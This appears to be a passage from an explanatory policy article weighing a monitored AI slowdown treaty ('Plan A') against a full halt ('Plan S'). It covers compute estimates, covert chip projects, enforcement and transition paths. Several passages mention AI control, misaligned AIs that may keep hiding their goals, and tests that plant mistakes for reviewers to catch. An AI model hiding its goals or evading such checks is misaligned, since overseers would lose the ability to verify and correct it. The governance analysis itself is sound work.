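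A full halt might leave the world with far fewer chips than Plan A, so a failure would do less damage. If the council used its power to cap chip production, a halt would largely avoid Plan A's compute overhang. That overhang would matter slightly more than Davidson assumed, because the AI Futures Project's best guess is now that cutting compute tenfold makes an intelligence explosion six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. A halt could therefore be safer than Plan A even if it were more likely to fail.

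The argument about support is partly about money. Participants in the discussion of AI Futures Project's announcement compared Plan A with a more drastic version of Plan S that would dismantle the chip industry. One guessed that Plan A would cause a stock market crash 30–50% as large as the one caused by the drastic plan, because investors would not know whether the initial pause would end. Another thought that delaying enormous growth by a century should cost investors more than twice as much as delaying it by ten years. MIRI's halt would keep chip factories running, so it would probably cost less than dismantling them, but companies could no longer profit from improving their models.

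A full halt is much easier to explain to voters than a deal that allows expert-level AIs in monitored data centres next to a rival's border. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until it had strong public support and scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely. But people gave up nothing by signing, so the signatures are weak evidence of whether they would accept the losses from a halt.

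The authors' other main worry is that a small covert project would count for more once everyone else had stopped. With 100,000 hidden H100s, a government could do about 3 × 10²⁷ operations in a year:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 3 × 10²⁷

That is about 3,000 times the largest new training run the halt would normally allow. Under Plan A, the same project would compete with companies that had billions of chips.

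A halt would also make it harder to collect that many chips. If chips lasted five years and factories only replaced worn-out ones in a world stock of 300 million, the factories would make 60 million a year. A leak of one in a thousand would give covert projects 60,000 new chips a year, and at most about 300,000 working ones at a time. The same leak rate under Plan A could hide about 30 million. Each hidden chip would matter more under a halt, but there could be far fewer of them.

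One of the authors conceded in the same discussion that Plan S is a serious proposal and "might even be better than Plan A." They have worked it out in much less detail than Plan A, and their list of open questions includes a request for a full scenario about it.

### The case for stopping

Nate Soares calls Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen, but he doubts it would work as written. He thinks the honest answer on alignment is probably that nobody should try to reach superintelligence with anything like modern methods. He also thinks people would be unlikely to listen to that answer, so he worries about wrong ones.

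Scher and colleagues give reasons for the same pessimism. Early human-level AIs may be too weak to solve alignment quickly, while more capable ones would be more dangerous to rely on. The AIs might also be misaligned, and people might be unable to get useful work out of them safely. Plan A aims to deal with this through control, open research and years of experiments on AIs at a fixed level. Nobody has tried either approach on AIs that capable, so there is little direct evidence about who is right.

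A halt does not fully avoid the problem. If people ever want superintelligence, somebody will have to judge whether an alignment method works, and may need AI to help. During a halt, safety researchers could study only existing models and small new ones unless the coalition gave them exemptions, and that research might teach them little about more advanced systems. But governments would at least not be relying on millions of AIs whose work they could not check.

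A bright line is also easier to enforce. Inspectors can add up the operations in a training run, but two governments could argue for months about whether a model had reached the level of a top human expert. This advantage is much smaller for research, because officials would still have to decide which work advanced general capabilities. Exemptions would make even the training limit less clear.

A longer delay would also leave time for other remedies. In the discussion of the announcement, one participant argued that the extra time would be for enhancing human intelligence. This participant thinks we may be further from understanding alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the moon, and said people should leave the decision to wiser successors, just as nobody should make an irreversible life decision while drunk.

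One Plan A co-author replied that smarter people might build superintelligence faster, since OpenAI and Anthropic already employ many very intelligent people. The same co-author thinks enhancement would take at least about forty years to make a large difference to the whole population's intelligence, because most parents would wait until the first enhanced children had grown up. A researcher in the discussion thinks that editing genes before birth is quite likely to work within two decades, but that enhancing adults is a lot harder. A child born with edited genes in 2045 would not be an adult until the 2060s. One co-author estimates that a slowdown has a 50% chance of breaking down each decade, which would give an agreement about a 6% chance of lasting forty years.

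The participant who proposed dismantling the chip industry hopes the world would become more peaceful and democratic by default, and compares the next hundred years with Europe's progress since 1926. That century ended well for much of Europe, but it included the Second World War, and an agreement on AI would probably not survive a war like that.

### Moving from one agreement to the other

Soares thinks Plan A might produce evidence that convinces world leaders to switch to Plan S. Researchers might find, for example, that AIs keep hiding their goals despite every attempt to train them not to, or that alignment methods fail each time the ceiling rises. He thinks governments might heed this evidence and stop if they were especially competent and lucky, so attempting Plan A "doesn't look completely fatal."

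Governments could make this more likely by agreeing on the warnings in advance. They could have researchers plant subtle mistakes in alignment proposals and measure how often human and AI reviewers found them. If the reviewers missed too many, the capability ceiling would freeze automatically and rise again only if both governments agreed. The reviews would test Soares's main worry directly, and the automatic freeze would mean that neither president had to take the first step.

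Plan A begins with something like a halt. In the scenario, companies stop scaling up their models when the deal starts and resume in January 2030, once the governments trust each other's protections against the theft of model weights. The team says that companies could remain paused for longer if the governments were not confident in those protections. The treaty could make continuing the pause the default, so that a single doubtful government could prolong it.

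Switching to a full halt would become harder each year after scaling resumed. By 2033, the world's 30 billion H100-equivalents could together perform 10²⁴ operations, the halt's training limit, in about a thirtieth of a second, and inspectors would have to monitor far more chips to enforce that limit. Companies would also have published years of research that a halt could no longer keep secret. If methods had become ten times more efficient, governments would need to lower the limit to 10²³ FLOP to get the protection that 10²⁴ gives now. People would also already be using AIs good enough to do AI research.

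Some provisions would keep a full halt possible for longer. Governments could register every cluster above 16 H100s from the start and reserve the right to cap chip production. They could also delay publishing the methods most useful to a small project. Plan A's permission codes could then stop the newer chips, although a government would be reluctant to agree once its economy depended on them.

Going from a halt to a slowdown would be technically easier. Inspectors would already know where the chips were, and the council could raise the limits by consensus or exempt particular safety projects. Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting restrictions, including an alignment research field with a several-year track record, broad agreement that its methods work, and a development project that the whole world can monitor. They also list optional ways to stop a country from leaving,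 such as switches that let each side shut off the other's chips, chips that need approval from several countries, and data centres in third countries. Plan A relies on very similar tools, which may not be a coincidence, since Kokotajlo and Larsen both commented on MIRI's draft.

Restarting would be politically difficult because either power could veto it. A country that expected to fall behind once development resumed might keep finding the evidence for alignment inadequate. Governments could reduce this risk by agreeing at the outset on how to divide compute after a restart.

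The two countries could also start before choosing between a slowdown and a full halt. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), an earlier MIRI report, describes an "off switch", the ability to monitor and restrict dangerous AI work, which countries would build first and might later use for a halt. Scher and colleagues sketch a similar path in six stages, from joint declarations and secure communication channels to advance notice of large training runs and then to binding limits. The AI incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026 would fit into the second stage. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, however, advises against taking smaller steps first, because the situation may not become clearer until it is too late to stop.
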